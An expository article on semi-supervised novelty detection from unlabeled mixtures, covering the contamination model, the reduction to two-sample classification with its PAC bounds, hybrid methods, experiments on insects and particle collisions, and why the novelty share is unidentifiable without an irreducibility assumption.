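# Semi-supervised novelty detection from unlabeled mixtures and the irreducibility assumption

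## What does the learner have, and what must it learn?

Novelty detection is recognizing cases that do not belong to any known kind. Usually, the learner has examples of ordinary cases only and classifies as novel whatever looks unlike them. In semi-supervised novelty detection, the learner also has a batch of unlabeled cases that mixes ordinary cases and novelties in unknown proportion. It must learn a rule that picks out the novelties, both in that batch and among cases that arrive later.

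### An example from insect surveys

Ecologists sort insects from freshwater samples because shifts in the species present can reveal environmental change. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses this work as its motivating example. A classifier learns from a curated training set that contains only certain categories of insect. New field samples contain those categories plus some percentage of insects from species outside the training set. If the classifier cannot reject an insect, it will assign each of these to a known species, and the scientific conclusions will be wrong. The scientists want an alarm for, say, 95% of the insects from unknown species, but they also want few false alarms because a scientist has to examine every alarm.

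Unknown species are a routine problem in this field. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) state in *Open-Insect*, a benchmark built on moth photographs, that over 80% of insect species remain undescribed. Their test data include 197 images from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, which cover 133 species absent from the training data. Of these, 59 are probably new to science.

### The contamination model

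Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, put the setting into a form that needs only three distributions and one number. The nominal distribution, P0, generates the ordinary cases, here insects of the known species. The novelty distribution, P1, generates everything else. The clean sample consists of m independent draws from P0, and the unlabeled sample consists of n independent draws from the mixture

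PX = (1−π)P0 + πP1,

where π is the novelty share. One can picture each unlabeled case as the outcome of two steps. A biased coin first decides the hidden label, "novel" with probability π and "nominal" otherwise, and then P1 or P0 supplies the case itself. The learner receives the case without the label. This is the contamination model. At the outset the learner knows none of P0, P1, PX and π. With enough data it can learn P0 and PX as accurately as it likes, but P1 never appears on its own.

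The model makes the strong assumption that nominal cases follow the same distribution in both samples, which can easily fail. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (Jain, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) uses a training set of about 2.5 million photographs from citizen-science platforms and museum collections, but the insects to be recognized are in images from automated camera traps, with motion blur, uneven light and low resolution. A moth of a known species looks different in the two sets. Under the contamination model, every difference between PX and P0 is evidence of novelties, so a learner with these two samples would attribute differences caused by the change of camera to new species.

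A biased clean sample does similar damage. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives a medical example in which the labeled cases are diagnosed patients. Whether a sick person goes to a doctor depends on symptom severity and socioeconomic status, so diagnosed patients are not a representative sample of sick people.

The model also has two smaller conditions. The unlabeled sample must contain some novelties (π > 0), or it carries no information about P1. For the detector to work on later cases, the novelties among them must still come from P1, though their proportion may change.

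Novelties need not be rare. Experts labeled 52,948 insects in the camera-trap images of Jain and colleagues, and 37,105 of them (70%) were not moths, so most would be novelties for a detector whose nominal class is moths. π can also be small, provided that the unlabeled sample is large enough to contain a useful number of novelties.

P0 and P1 also don't have to occupy separate regions. In *CUBE*, a method for recognizing insect species, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that unknown local species may share wing shapes, textures and colors with known ones. A single such insect will look nominal however much data the learner has. Blanchard and colleagues point out that many of them together can still be detected, because they make the unlabeled sample denser in that region than expected from the clean sample. A learner with only the clean sample can't make this comparison.

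### Error rates and a running example

To define the main terms, suppose every insect falls into one of three cells, a, b and c, which might stand for three combinations of wing shape and color. Suppose also that a quarter of the unlabeled insects are novel (π = 0.25).

| Cell | P0 | P1 | PX | P1/P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.425 | 2.67 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 2 |

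The entry for b in the mixture is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.425. Among 1,000 unlabeled insects, we therefore expect 425 in cell b, of which 225 are nominal and 200 are novel. The learner cannot distinguish the two groups within the cell.

A detector is a rule that flags some cases as novel. Its false positive rate is the fraction of nominal cases that it flags, and the user sets a limit α on this rate. Its detection rate is the fraction of novelties that it flags. A detector that flags cell b has a false positive rate of 0.3 and a detection rate of 0.8. One that flags both b and c catches every novelty at a false positive rate of 0.4.

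The fraction of alarms that are false depends on π as well as on the two rates. Flagging b and c in the batch of 1,000 produces 550 alarms, of which 300 are false because the insects are nominal.

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is a case's probability under P1 divided by its probability under P0. The ratio matters because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests. Among all detectors with a given false positive rate, the one that flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios has the highest detection rate. In the example, that detector flags b first, then c, then a.

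Ranking the cells by their rarity among nominal insects would give a different order. Cell c is the rarest, so a detector based only on rarity would flag it first, catching 20% of the novelties at a false positive rate of 10%. Flagging a random third of the insects in cell b would catch about 27% at the same false positive rate. The learner cannot estimate the ratio directly because it has no sample from P1, but a reduction to ordinary classification avoids this problem.

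### Terms for sample size

Real data have many features instead of three cells, and the learner uses finite samples to pick its detector from a large set of candidate rules. The larger and more flexible the set, the more likely some rule is to look good on the sample by luck. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest collection of points that the rules can divide into flagged and unflagged in every possible way. For linear rules over d features it is d + 1, so a linear text classifier that counts 10,000 different words has a VC dimension of 10,001. With a higher VC dimension, the learner needs more data before error rates on the sample reliably match the true ones.

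Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, once the sample reaches a stated size, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. Here δ allows for an unlucky sample, and ε allows for the inaccuracy that remains even when the sample is representative. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, for example, if we repeated the sampling and training many times, the error would exceed 0.02 in at most 5% of the repetitions. Theorists usually also require that the necessary sample size grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε.

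### Ranking, estimating and promising

Researchers often conflate three aims that require different amounts of knowledge. One is to rank cases by how likely they are to be novel. Rankings are commonly scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novelty ranks above a randomly chosen nominal case, with ties counted as half. In the running example, the order b, c, a has an AUROC of 0.81. A learner can find a good ranking without knowing π. Bekker and Davis note that a classifier trained only to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones puts cases in the right order if the labeled cases are a fair sample of their class.

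A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor tool. On the Panama images, the method of Tan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 96.1%, but the area under its precision–recall curve, which falls when many of the flagged cases are nominal, was only 38.8%. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unknown insects, the method also flagged 16.1% of the known ones. If the known images were the 18,163 that the benchmark sets aside for testing in that region, the method raised roughly 2,900 false alarms and 187 correct ones.

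Similarly, because few taxonomists are available to check the alarms, Chen and colleagues also report the detection rate at a false positive rate below 5%. They find that methods with a high AUROC on their benchmark tend to do better by this measure too.

Estimating π is a separate task, and sometimes it is the only one needed, as when an ecologist wants to know what fraction of a catch belongs to unknown species but not which individuals do. The estimate also helps the user work out how many alarms are likely to be genuine. P0 and PX alone do not determine π, so estimating it also requires irreducibility, the assumption that P1 is not itself a mixture containing P0.

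Someone who promises a detection rate needs both a detector and some knowledge of π. Take again the detector that flags cell b. The learner can measure that it flags 30% of clean cases and 42.5% of unlabeled ones. Its detection rate, d, then satisfies

0.425 = (1−π) × 0.3 + π × d,

and only with π = 0.25 in hand does this give d = 0.8. The detector may be the best available at its false positive rate while its owner has no idea what fraction of novelties slips past it.

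Blanchard and colleagues fix the limit α on false positives and seek the highest detection rate within it, which does not require knowing π. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) instead fix the detection rate and try to keep false positives low. This is closer to what the user wants from a survey meant to find new species or from a safety system, but their guarantee assumes that the user knows an upper bound on π.

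### The same model under other names

Several research communities work on this model, each with its own notation. In mixture proportion estimation, the goal is to estimate the weight of a known component in a mixture, given samples from the component and from the mixture. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, describes it as a fundamental tool for learning when labels are noisy or missing. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, write the mixture as F = (1−κ*)G + κ*H, where H is the known component and κ* is its weight.

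Positive and unlabeled (PU) learning trains a two-class classifier when only one class has labels. The labeled class is called "positive" because it is usually the one of interest, such as web pages that a user has visited. In the insect case the labeled class is the nominal one, so "positive" means ordinary, but a "false positive" in novelty detection is an ordinary case flagged as novel. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues use the term "open category detection" and call novelties "aliens".

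| Meaning | Novelty detection | Mixture proportion estimation | PU learning | Open category detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | P0, nominal | H, known component | positive class | D0, nominal |
| Novelties | P1 | G, unknown component | negative class | Da, aliens |
| Unlabeled data | PX | F | unlabeled data | Dm, mixture |
| Share of ordinary cases | 1−π | κ* | class prior | 1−α |
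| Share of novelties | π | 1−κ* | 1 − class prior | α |

The letters α and π cause most of the confusion because their meanings vary between sources. In open category detection, α is the novelty share; in Bekker and Davis, it is the class prior; and in novelty detection, it is the limit on the false positive rate. *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) uses π for the share of the labeled class, which is 1−π in the notation of the contamination model.

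Data for PU learning can also be collected in two ways. In the single-training-set scenario, one sample is drawn from the whole population and some of its positive cases are labeled. In the case-control scenario, the labeled and unlabeled samples are drawn separately, as in the contamination model. Many methods work in both scenarios, but the formulas differ.

### Origins

The theory began with learning from positive and unlabeled (PU) examples. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, defined a PAC model of this problem and showed that learning from positive data requires extra information about the underlying distribution. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002), in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, studied how to find documents on one topic in a mixed collection, and gave sample-size bounds in terms of the VC dimension. Scott and Blanchard (2009),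 in *Novelty detection*, brought unlabeled data to novelty detection, with a user-set limit on false positives and no assumption about what the novelties look like. The full version, by Blanchard and colleagues (2010), also covers the estimation of π. Unlike the earlier PAC work, it allows P0 and P1 to overlap.

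## How can a detector be learned without labeled novelties?

The learner can train an ordinary two-class classifier to tell the clean sample from the unlabeled one, and then use that classifier as a novelty detector. Even if most of the unlabeled sample is nominal, the rule that best separates nominal cases from the mixture at any given false positive rate also best separates them from novelties. Scott and Blanchard proved this, as did Blanchard and colleagues.

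### The reduction to ordinary classification

Write p0, p1 and pX for the densities of P0, P1 and PX, or for the cell probabilities in the insect example. Dividing the mixture equation by p0 gives

pX/p0 = (1−π) + π · p1/p0.

The right-hand side is a linear function of p1/p0 with slope π. When π > 0, ranking cases by pX/p0 therefore gives the same order as ranking them by p1/p0.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best novelty detector flags the cases with the highest p1/p0 until it has flagged a fraction α of nominal cases. The best rule for telling the mixture from nominal cases does the same with pX/p0, which ranks cases in the same order. Because α is measured under P0 in both problems, the two rules are identical. The learner can estimate pX/p0 from its two samples, and the argument requires only that π be positive.

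In practice the learner rarely estimates the ratio directly. A classifier trained on two samples of equal size estimates the probability that a case came from the unlabeled one, which is r/(1+r) for r = pX/p0. This rises with r, so the classifier's score also puts the cases in the right order. For the three cells of the running example, where π = 0.25, an ideal classifier gives these scores:

| Cell | p1/p0 | pX/p0 | Classifier's score | Probability of being novel |
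|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 |
| b | 2.67 | 1.42 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| c | 2 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The score is not the probability that a case is novel. Cell a contains no novelties but still scores 0.43. Converting the score into that probability requires π, which the learner would have to estimate separately.

Setting the threshold is easy. The learner runs the classifier on clean cases held back from training and picks the score that only a fraction α of them exceed. To flag cases in the unlabeled batch itself, the learner should not use a classifier trained on those same cases. The usual remedy is to split the batch into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others.

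The argument holds for individual cases, but Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) point out in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, a review of searches for unknown particles, that it does not extend to whole collections. A collection's likelihood ratio is the product of its members' ratios, and the product of the pX/p0 values may rank collections differently from the product of the p1/p0 values.

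The clean sample need not be perfectly clean, at least for the ranking. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, consider two samples that are both mixtures. Suppose the unlabeled sample has novelty share π, the supposedly clean sample has a smaller share π′, and L = p1/p0. The ratio of the two densities is then

(πL + 1 − π) / (π′L + 1 − π′),

and its derivative with respect to L is (π − π′)/(π′L + 1 − π′)². This is positive whenever π > π′, so the order survives, and the learner needs neither share to find it.

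Contamination does affect the threshold. If 5% of the "clean" insects are novel, the detector that flags cell b will flag 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 32.5% of them, although its false positive rate is 30%. A learner that treats the sample as pure would set a stricter threshold than necessary and miss some novelties. Metodiev and colleagues, who have no pure sample, suggest setting the threshold with a small extra pair of samples whose class proportions are known.

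### What happens when the classifier is only nearly optimal

With finite data the learner finds a rule that is close to the best one for separating nominal cases from the mixture. It needs to know how close that rule is to the best novelty detector. Theorem 1 of Blanchard and colleagues answers this with three error rates for a rule f:

- R0(f) is the false positive rate.
- R1(f) is the fraction of novelties that f misses.
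- RX(f) is the fraction of unlabeled cases that f leaves unflagged.

The learner chooses f from some fixed set of rules, such as all linear classifiers. Let L1 be the amount by which R1(f) exceeds the lowest value that any rule in the set achieves with a false positive rate of at most α. Let LX be the same shortfall for RX. The theorem has two parts. If π > 0, a rule minimizes RX within the limit α exactly when it minimizes R1 and has a false positive rate of exactly α. And if a rule overshoots the limit by at most ε, so that R0(f) ≤ α + ε, then

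L1 ≤ (LX + (1−π)ε) / π.

An unflagged case in the mixture is either a missed novelty or a nominal case, so RX = πR1 + (1−π)(1−R0). The same equation holds for the best rule, with R0 = α. Subtracting the best rule's equation from the first gives LX = πL1 − (1−π)(R0 − α), and solving for L1 gives the bound.

In the running example with α = 0.3, the best rule flags cell b, which holds 42.5% of the mixture. A worse rule with the same false positive rate flags cell c and a random third of cell a, which together hold 27.5%. The worse rule flags 15 percentage points less of the mixture, but its detection rate on novelties is 60 points lower, 20% instead of 80%. The gap on novelties is 1/π = 4 times the gap on the mixture.

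The ε term can loosen the bound just as much. When a rule flags extra nominal cases, it also flags more of the mixture, which looks like success in the classification problem, so the bound has to correct for this false gain. If only 1% of the mixture is novel, flagging an extra 1% of nominal cases raises the flagged share of the mixture about as much as catching every novelty would. An overshoot of one percentage point in the false positive rate then adds 99 points to the bound, which guarantees almost nothing. For the bound to be useful, the overshoot has to be much smaller than π.

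The theorem needs one condition, which Blanchard and colleagues label (A). For every α between 0 and 1, some rule in the set must have a false positive rate of exactly α and miss as few novelties as any rule in the set with a false positive rate of at most α.

The three cells show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the learner must flag whole cells and the false positive rate may not exceed 0.7, an unrealistically high limit chosen to make the effect easy to see. Flagging b and c catches every novelty at a false positive rate of 0.4 and flags 55% of the mixture. Flagging a and c catches only 20% of novelties at a false positive rate of 0.7, but flags 57.5% of the mixture. A learner that maximizes the flagged share of the mixture would therefore choose a and c. If the learner may also flag cases at random within a cell, it can flag b, c and half of a. This rule catches every novelty and flags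 77.5% of the mixture at a false positive rate of 0.7, so maximizing the flagged share again maximizes the share of novelties caught.

Condition (A) is mild for most real data. Blanchard and colleagues note that it is easy to verify for linear classifiers, decision trees and other common sets of classifiers when the features have a continuous distribution. For discrete data, it is enough to allow rules that flag some cases at random, apart from a technical limit argument.

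### How much data the method needs

Theorem 2 turns the reduction into a guarantee for a specific procedure. Among the rules in a set of VC dimension V, the learner picks the one that flags the largest share of the unlabeled sample while flagging at most a fraction α of the clean sample, plus a small tolerance. With m clean and n unlabeled cases, define

ε_k = √((V log k − log δ)/k).

Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

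R0 − α ≤ c′ε_m and R1 − R1* ≤ c′(ε_n + ε_m)/π,

where R1* is the fraction of novelties that the best rule in the set misses and c′ is a constant that does not depend on the distributions. (The published theorem has ε_n in the bound on false positives. This appears to be a slip, because the learner measures false positives on the m clean cases.)

π does not appear in the bound on false positives. It appears in the bound on missed novelties because the learner sees novelties only through their effect on the mixture. An error of a given size in the flagged share of the mixture corresponds to an error 1/π times as large in the flagged share of novelties. When π falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the bound grows by a factor of 25. Since ε_k shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, the learner would need about 625 times as much data to make up for it, and it would need more of both kinds.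 A larger unlabeled sample alone does not help once errors in the clean sample dominate.

The factor of 1/π in the bound comes partly from the rarity of novelties and partly from the missing labels. If someone labeled the πn novelties in the unlabeled sample, the same type of bound would shrink like 1/√(πn), so rarity alone would contribute a factor of 1/√π. For π = 0.01, the factor is 10 with labels and 100 without them. Scott and Blanchard remark that a small π makes the problem harder in practice and that this difficulty is unavoidable.

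The square-root rate is also hard to improve. In *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) study the underlying task of minimizing errors on one class subject to a limit on errors on the other. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can beat the square-root rate for all distributions if the set of rules "separates three points". A set does this if it contains two rules for which some case is flagged only by the first, another only by the second, and a third by neither. Every set with a VC dimension of 3 or more has this property. Faster rates are possible for some very simple sets, such as thresholds on a single measurement. Their result concerns samples from the two classes being separated, here P0 and PX, so it supports the square root in Theorem 2 but does not by itself establish that 1/π is the best possible factor.

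For a linear rule on ten features (V = 11), with 10,000 cases in each sample, δ = 0.05 and π = 0.25, the bound on the shortfall in detection is about 0.82 times c′, which is close to useless. With a million cases in each sample, it is 0.10 times c′. Blanchard and colleagues say that such bounds tend to be too loose in practice, and that finding the best rule in the set is computationally infeasible.

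More usefully, the theorem implies that as data accumulate, the excess of missed novelties goes to zero for any P1, and that the detector approaches the best of all possible rules if the learner also enlarges its set of rules at a suitable pace. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the bounds Liu, Lee and colleagues proved in 2002 for the same kind of procedure do not imply this. Theorem 1 also applies to any other way of training the classifier, because it compares only the error rates of the finished rule.

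The third part of Theorem 2 concerns precision, the share of flagged cases that are novel. Here the factor multiplying the error is one over the share of the mixture that the best rule flags. That share is at least (1−π)α, so for rare novelties the factor depends mainly on α, the limit the user has chosen. The learner's precision can therefore approach the best rule's without the 1/π penalty, although the best rule's own precision may be poor when novelties are rare.

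### Comparison with flagging whatever is rare

The usual alternative, which Blanchard and colleagues call the inductive method, needs only the clean sample. It estimates the nominal density p0 and flags cases where p0 is low. This is the same as flagging cases where the likelihood ratio p1/p0 is high, if the novelty density p1 is constant. The method is therefore the best possible detector if novelties are spread uniformly over the region where nominal cases occur. Anyone who uses it is making an assumption about novelties, even if unintentionally. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the method as a test against a constant density.

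In the running example, the false positive limit is 0.3 and rules must flag whole cells. The inductive method must stop after flagging cell c, because adding cell b would raise its false positive rate to 0.4. It catches 20% of novelties, while the mixture method flags cell b and catches 80%.

Most of that gap comes from the coarse cells. If the inductive method may flag a random two thirds of cell b along with cell c, it catches 73% of the novelties. The gap is wider when novelties lie where nominal cases are common. If all the novelties fell in cell a, which holds 60% of nominal insects, the inductive method would catch none until it had flagged all of c and b, at a false positive rate of 0.4. The mixture method would flag cell a first. With the false positive rate limited to 0.3, it would flag a random half of that cell and catch half the novelties.

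Low density is also a problematic criterion because it depends on how a measurement is expressed. Amram and colleagues give the example of a measurement whose density is highest at zero and falls off exponentially. If the analyst records its square root instead, the density at zero becomes zero, and the most typical value becomes the most anomalous. Other transformations make the density flat, so that no value is rarer than any other. A ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a transformation multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

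Methods that avoid estimating the density have similar biases. Physicists often use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case and tries to reconstruct it, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. Amram and colleagues describe an example with jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets picks out the more complex jets from top quarks, but one trained on top-quark jets is poor at picking out ordinary jets, because simple jets are easy to reconstruct even without training on them.

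The inductive method still has the advantage of needing no unlabeled batch, so it can flag the first novelty that appears. Amram and colleagues recommend methods of this type for real-time detection. The inductive method also works when the unlabeled sample contains no novelties.

### When the unlabeled sample contains no novelties

If π = 0, the mixture is the nominal distribution, so the ratio pX/p0 equals 1 everywhere. The learner is then trying to separate two samples from the same source, and no rule does this better than chance. With finite samples, the classifier will fit random differences between them, and its ranking will have nothing to do with novelty.

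The bound on false positives in Theorem 2 does not involve π, so the detector still stays within its false positive limit. With α = 0.05 and a batch of 1,000 nominal cases, it raises about 50 alarms, all of them false. The user may not notice, because that number of alarms looks like normal operation.

Blanchard and colleagues propose a hybrid method for users who cannot be sure that π is positive. The learner replaces a small random fraction p_n of the unlabeled sample with artificial points drawn uniformly from a region that contains all nominal cases, then trains the classifier as before. If there are no real novelties, the uniform points are the only difference between the two samples, and the classifier learns to flag regions of low nominal density, as the inductive method does. Any real novelties outnumber the uniform points once p_n is small enough, so the classifier learns to find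 them.

In the running example, we spread the artificial points evenly over the three cells. With π = 0, any positive p_n gives the order c, b, a, the same order as the inductive method. With π = 0.25, the hybrid gives the correct order b, c, a if fewer than about 7% of the points are artificial. Above that share, cell c ranks ahead of cell b.

Theorem 3 gives a bound for each situation. Let L̃X be the classifier's shortfall on the modified sample, and let L2 be its shortfall as a detector of uniformly distributed novelties. If the false positive rate is at most α + ε, then

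for π = 0: L2 ≤ (L̃X + (1−p_n)ε) / p_n,

for π > 0: L1 ≤ (L̃X + (1−π)(1−p_n)ε + p_n) / (π(1−p_n)).

How quickly p_n, the fraction of artificial points, should shrink depends on whether π is zero. When π = 0, the artificial points serve as the novelties, and dividing by p_n has the same effect as dividing by a small π, so p_n must shrink more slowly than the estimation errors. When π > 0, the artificial points are contamination that adds p_n to the error, so p_n should shrink quickly.

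Suppose both samples grow together and the errors L̃X and ε shrink like n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms. Then p_n = n^(−1/4) balances the two bounds, and both shrink like n^(−1/4), much more slowly than the errors. At n = 10,000, the fraction p_n would be 10%, and the bound for π > 0 would be larger than 1 for any novelty share of 10% or less. The guarantee would therefore be useful only when novelties are common, though the method may do better than its guarantee.

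Blanchard and colleagues note that the user can draw the artificial points from any distribution that expresses a prior guess about novelties, not just a uniform one.

Lau and colleagues use a related idea when some anomalies are labeled but other types may appear later. In their example, a clinic's known sick patients all have high blood pressure. A classifier trained on them would treat a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy, since low values are even rarer among the known sick than among the healthy. Adding artificial anomalies drawn from a uniform distribution to the training data corrects this. They prove a convergence guarantee for neural networks trained this way and report gains on five real-world datasets. The mixture method can also miss kinds of novelty that first appear after training.

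### The experiments of 2010

Blanchard and colleagues tested these methods on 18 standard classification datasets with between 2 and 300 features. They treated one class as nominal and the other as novel, and discarded the novel cases from the training data. They used half of the test data as the unlabeled sample and the other half to measure performance. They removed cases to set π to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 or 0. They repeated each experiment on 100 random partitions of the data, or 20 for two of the datasets, and averaged the AUROC.

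The detectors used kernel density estimates, which place a small Gaussian bump on each data point and add them up. The mixture method divided the estimate for the unlabeled sample by the estimate for the clean sample. The inductive method used the clean estimate alone, so its results do not depend on π. Tuning the width of the bumps used no novelty labels. A one-class support vector machine, then a popular inductive method, performed much like the density estimate.

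| Dataset | Features | Inductive | Mixture, π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 2 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| thyroid | 5 | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.590 |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.557 | 0.515 | 0.556 |
| heart | 13 | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| waveform | 21 | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.520 |
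| splice | 60 | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

When half the unlabeled sample was novel, the mixture method beat the inductive one on 14 of the 18 datasets, sometimes by a large margin. On splice, a dataset of DNA sequences, its AUROC was 0.935, against 0.415 for the inductive method. An AUROC below 0.5 means the inductive method ranked novelties as more ordinary than nominal cases, which it also did on ionosphere and on a dataset of web pages.

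The advantage faded as novelties became rarer. The mixture method won on 8 datasets at π = 0.2 and on 7 at π = 0.1. On breast-cancer at π = 0.1 it scored 0.515, barely better than guessing, against 0.654. That test set has only 77 cases, so an unlabeled half with 10% novelties contains about three novelties. At π = 0 the scores on all 18 datasets lay between 0.43 and 0.59, as expected when a classifier compares two samples from the same distribution.

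Dimension also mattered, as all seven wins at π = 0.1 were on datasets with at least 20 features. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the assumption of uniformly distributed novelties breaks down as the number of features grows.

They also ran three hybrids, in which the added uniform points numbered 100%, 50% or 10% of the unlabeled sample. For each dataset they ranked the five methods from 1 (best) to 5 and averaged the ranks:

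| π | Inductive | Mixture | Hybrid, 100% | Hybrid, 50% | Hybrid, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.28 | 1.94 | 3.44 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.28 | 3.06 |
| 0 | 1.89 | 4.39 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 3.11 |

Two methods differed significantly, at the 10% level, if their average ranks were more than 1.30 apart. The mixture method was clearly better than the inductive one at π = 0.5 and clearly worse at π = 0. At π = 0.2 and 0.1, they did not differ significantly. The hybrids did best at these two values, and the 50% version was significantly better than the plain mixture method at π = 0.1. A hybrid was the safest of the five methods for a user with a few hundred cases and no idea of π.

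These results date from 2010 and come from small datasets and a simple classifier. The AUROC also averages over all false positive rates, whereas the theory concerns one chosen limit on that rate. Both samples came from the same dataset, so their nominal cases matched by construction, and this condition is the most likely to fail in practice.

### A test on particle collisions

Particle physicists have since used the reduction on datasets large enough that a 1% share of novelties is still a large number. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes a search for unknown particles at the Large Hadron Collider, with up to 4.5 million collision events in a single search region. To check that the approach works on real data, the physicists also used it to find a known particle, the top quark.

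They selected events with two jets, of which about 1% in the relevant range came from pairs of top quarks. They split the events into two samples by the mass of one jet, putting events inside a chosen mass window in one sample and the rest in the other. They trained a classifier to separate the samples using only the properties of the other jet. In ordinary events the two jets are largely unrelated, so the second jet should look the same in both samples. In a top-quark event both jets come from top quarks, so a window near the top quark's mass also collects second jets that come from top quarks.

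The physicists trained on half the events and applied the classifier to the other half. With windows of 105–220 and 145–250 GeV, the most anomalous 0.1% of jets contained a large excess of top quarks. With a window of 65–150 GeV, which excludes the peak at about 175 GeV, the classifier failed to find them. Performance was the detection rate divided by the square root of the false positive rate, which measures how much a selection strengthens the statistical evidence for a signal. By this measure, the best classifier was only about 15% worse than one trained on labeled simulations.

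The share of novelties mattered here as well. For the 105–220 GeV window, an extra selection step raised the share of top-quark events from 1% to about 2.5%, and the resulting classifier was better. In a separate test, the collaboration added simulated events from a hypothetical particle to real data. The classifier detected a larger fraction of these events when the training data contained more of them. Uninformative features also hurt detection. Adding two measurements designed to recognize a particular type of quark improved detection of particles that decay into that quark but generally worsened detection of other particles.

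Matching the nominal cases took the most care. Amram and colleagues warn that when novelties are rare, even a slight difference between the ordinary events in the two samples will usually dominate the training. The CMS physicists saw this problem in simulations of their main search that contained no new particles. The two samples came from different ranges of total mass, and jets in heavier events tend to have more momentum. One version of the classifier used that difference, which strongly distorted the mass distribution of the events it selected, and such a distortion can look like a new particle. Reweighting the jets so that their momentum matched in both samples made the mass distribution smooth again.

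## Why can the share of novelties not be identified without an extra assumption?

The learner can't work out the share of novelties, π, even if the nominal cases in the two samples have the same distribution and both samples are so large that the learner knows P0 and PX exactly. Some novelties may have the same distribution as nominal cases, and PX is the same whether they are counted as nominal or novel.

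### Two explanations of the same data

Take any mixture PX = (1−π)P0 + πP1 and any number γ between 0 and 1−π. Move an amount γ of P0 from the nominal part of the mixture to the novel part. The novelty share rises to π + γ, and the novelty distribution becomes

P1′ = (πP1 + γP0) / (π + γ).

The sum (1−π−γ)P0 + (π+γ)P1′ is still PX. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even π = 1 fits, with P1 = PX, which would mean that the unlabeled sample contains no nominal cases.

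In the running example, moving γ = 0.0625 raises the novelty share from 0.25 to 0.3125:

| Cell | P0 | P1 if π = 0.25 | P1 if π = 0.3125 | PX in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.425 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.125 |

If π = 0.25, insects from unknown species never fall in cell a. If π = 0.3125, one in five novelties belongs to a lookalike species that is distributed over the three cells exactly as the known species are.

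More data cannot show which explanation is correct, because an estimator uses only the two samples, and these have the same distribution under both. An estimator that converges to 0.25 when π is 0.25 will therefore also converge to 0.25 when π is 0.3125.

Jain, White and colleagues (2016) show in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that the shares that fit the data always form an interval. Here the interval runs from 0.25 to 1. A smaller share, such as π = 0.2, does not fit because nominal insects alone would put 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the batch in cell a, which holds only 45%. A method that scores each value of π by how well it explains the data should therefore give the same score to every value from 0.25 to 1 and worse scores to values below 0.25.

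### What the learner can still know

The ranking of cases and the best detector at any given false positive rate depend only on pX/p0, so they are the same under every explanation. The detection rate is not. For a detector that flags a share F0 of nominal cases and a share FX of the mixture, it is

d = F0 + (FX − F0)/π.

For the detector that flags cell b, this is 0.3 + 0.125/π. The next table compares three of the values of π that fit the data.

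| Quantity | π = 0.25 | π = 0.3125 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the cells | b, c, a | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| Best detector at a false positive rate of 0.3 | flag b | flag b | flag b |
| Its detection rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.425 |
| Share of its alarms that are novel | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1 |
| AUROC of the ranking | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Rule with the fewest errors | flag nothing | flag b | flag everything |
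| Rule with the lowest balanced error | flag b and c | flag b and c | flag b and c |

The AUROC changes although the ranking does not, because the AUROC depends on the distribution of novelties, which differs between explanations. A user can still tell which of two rankings has the higher AUROC, since changing π multiplies both AUROCs' distances from 0.5 by the same factor.

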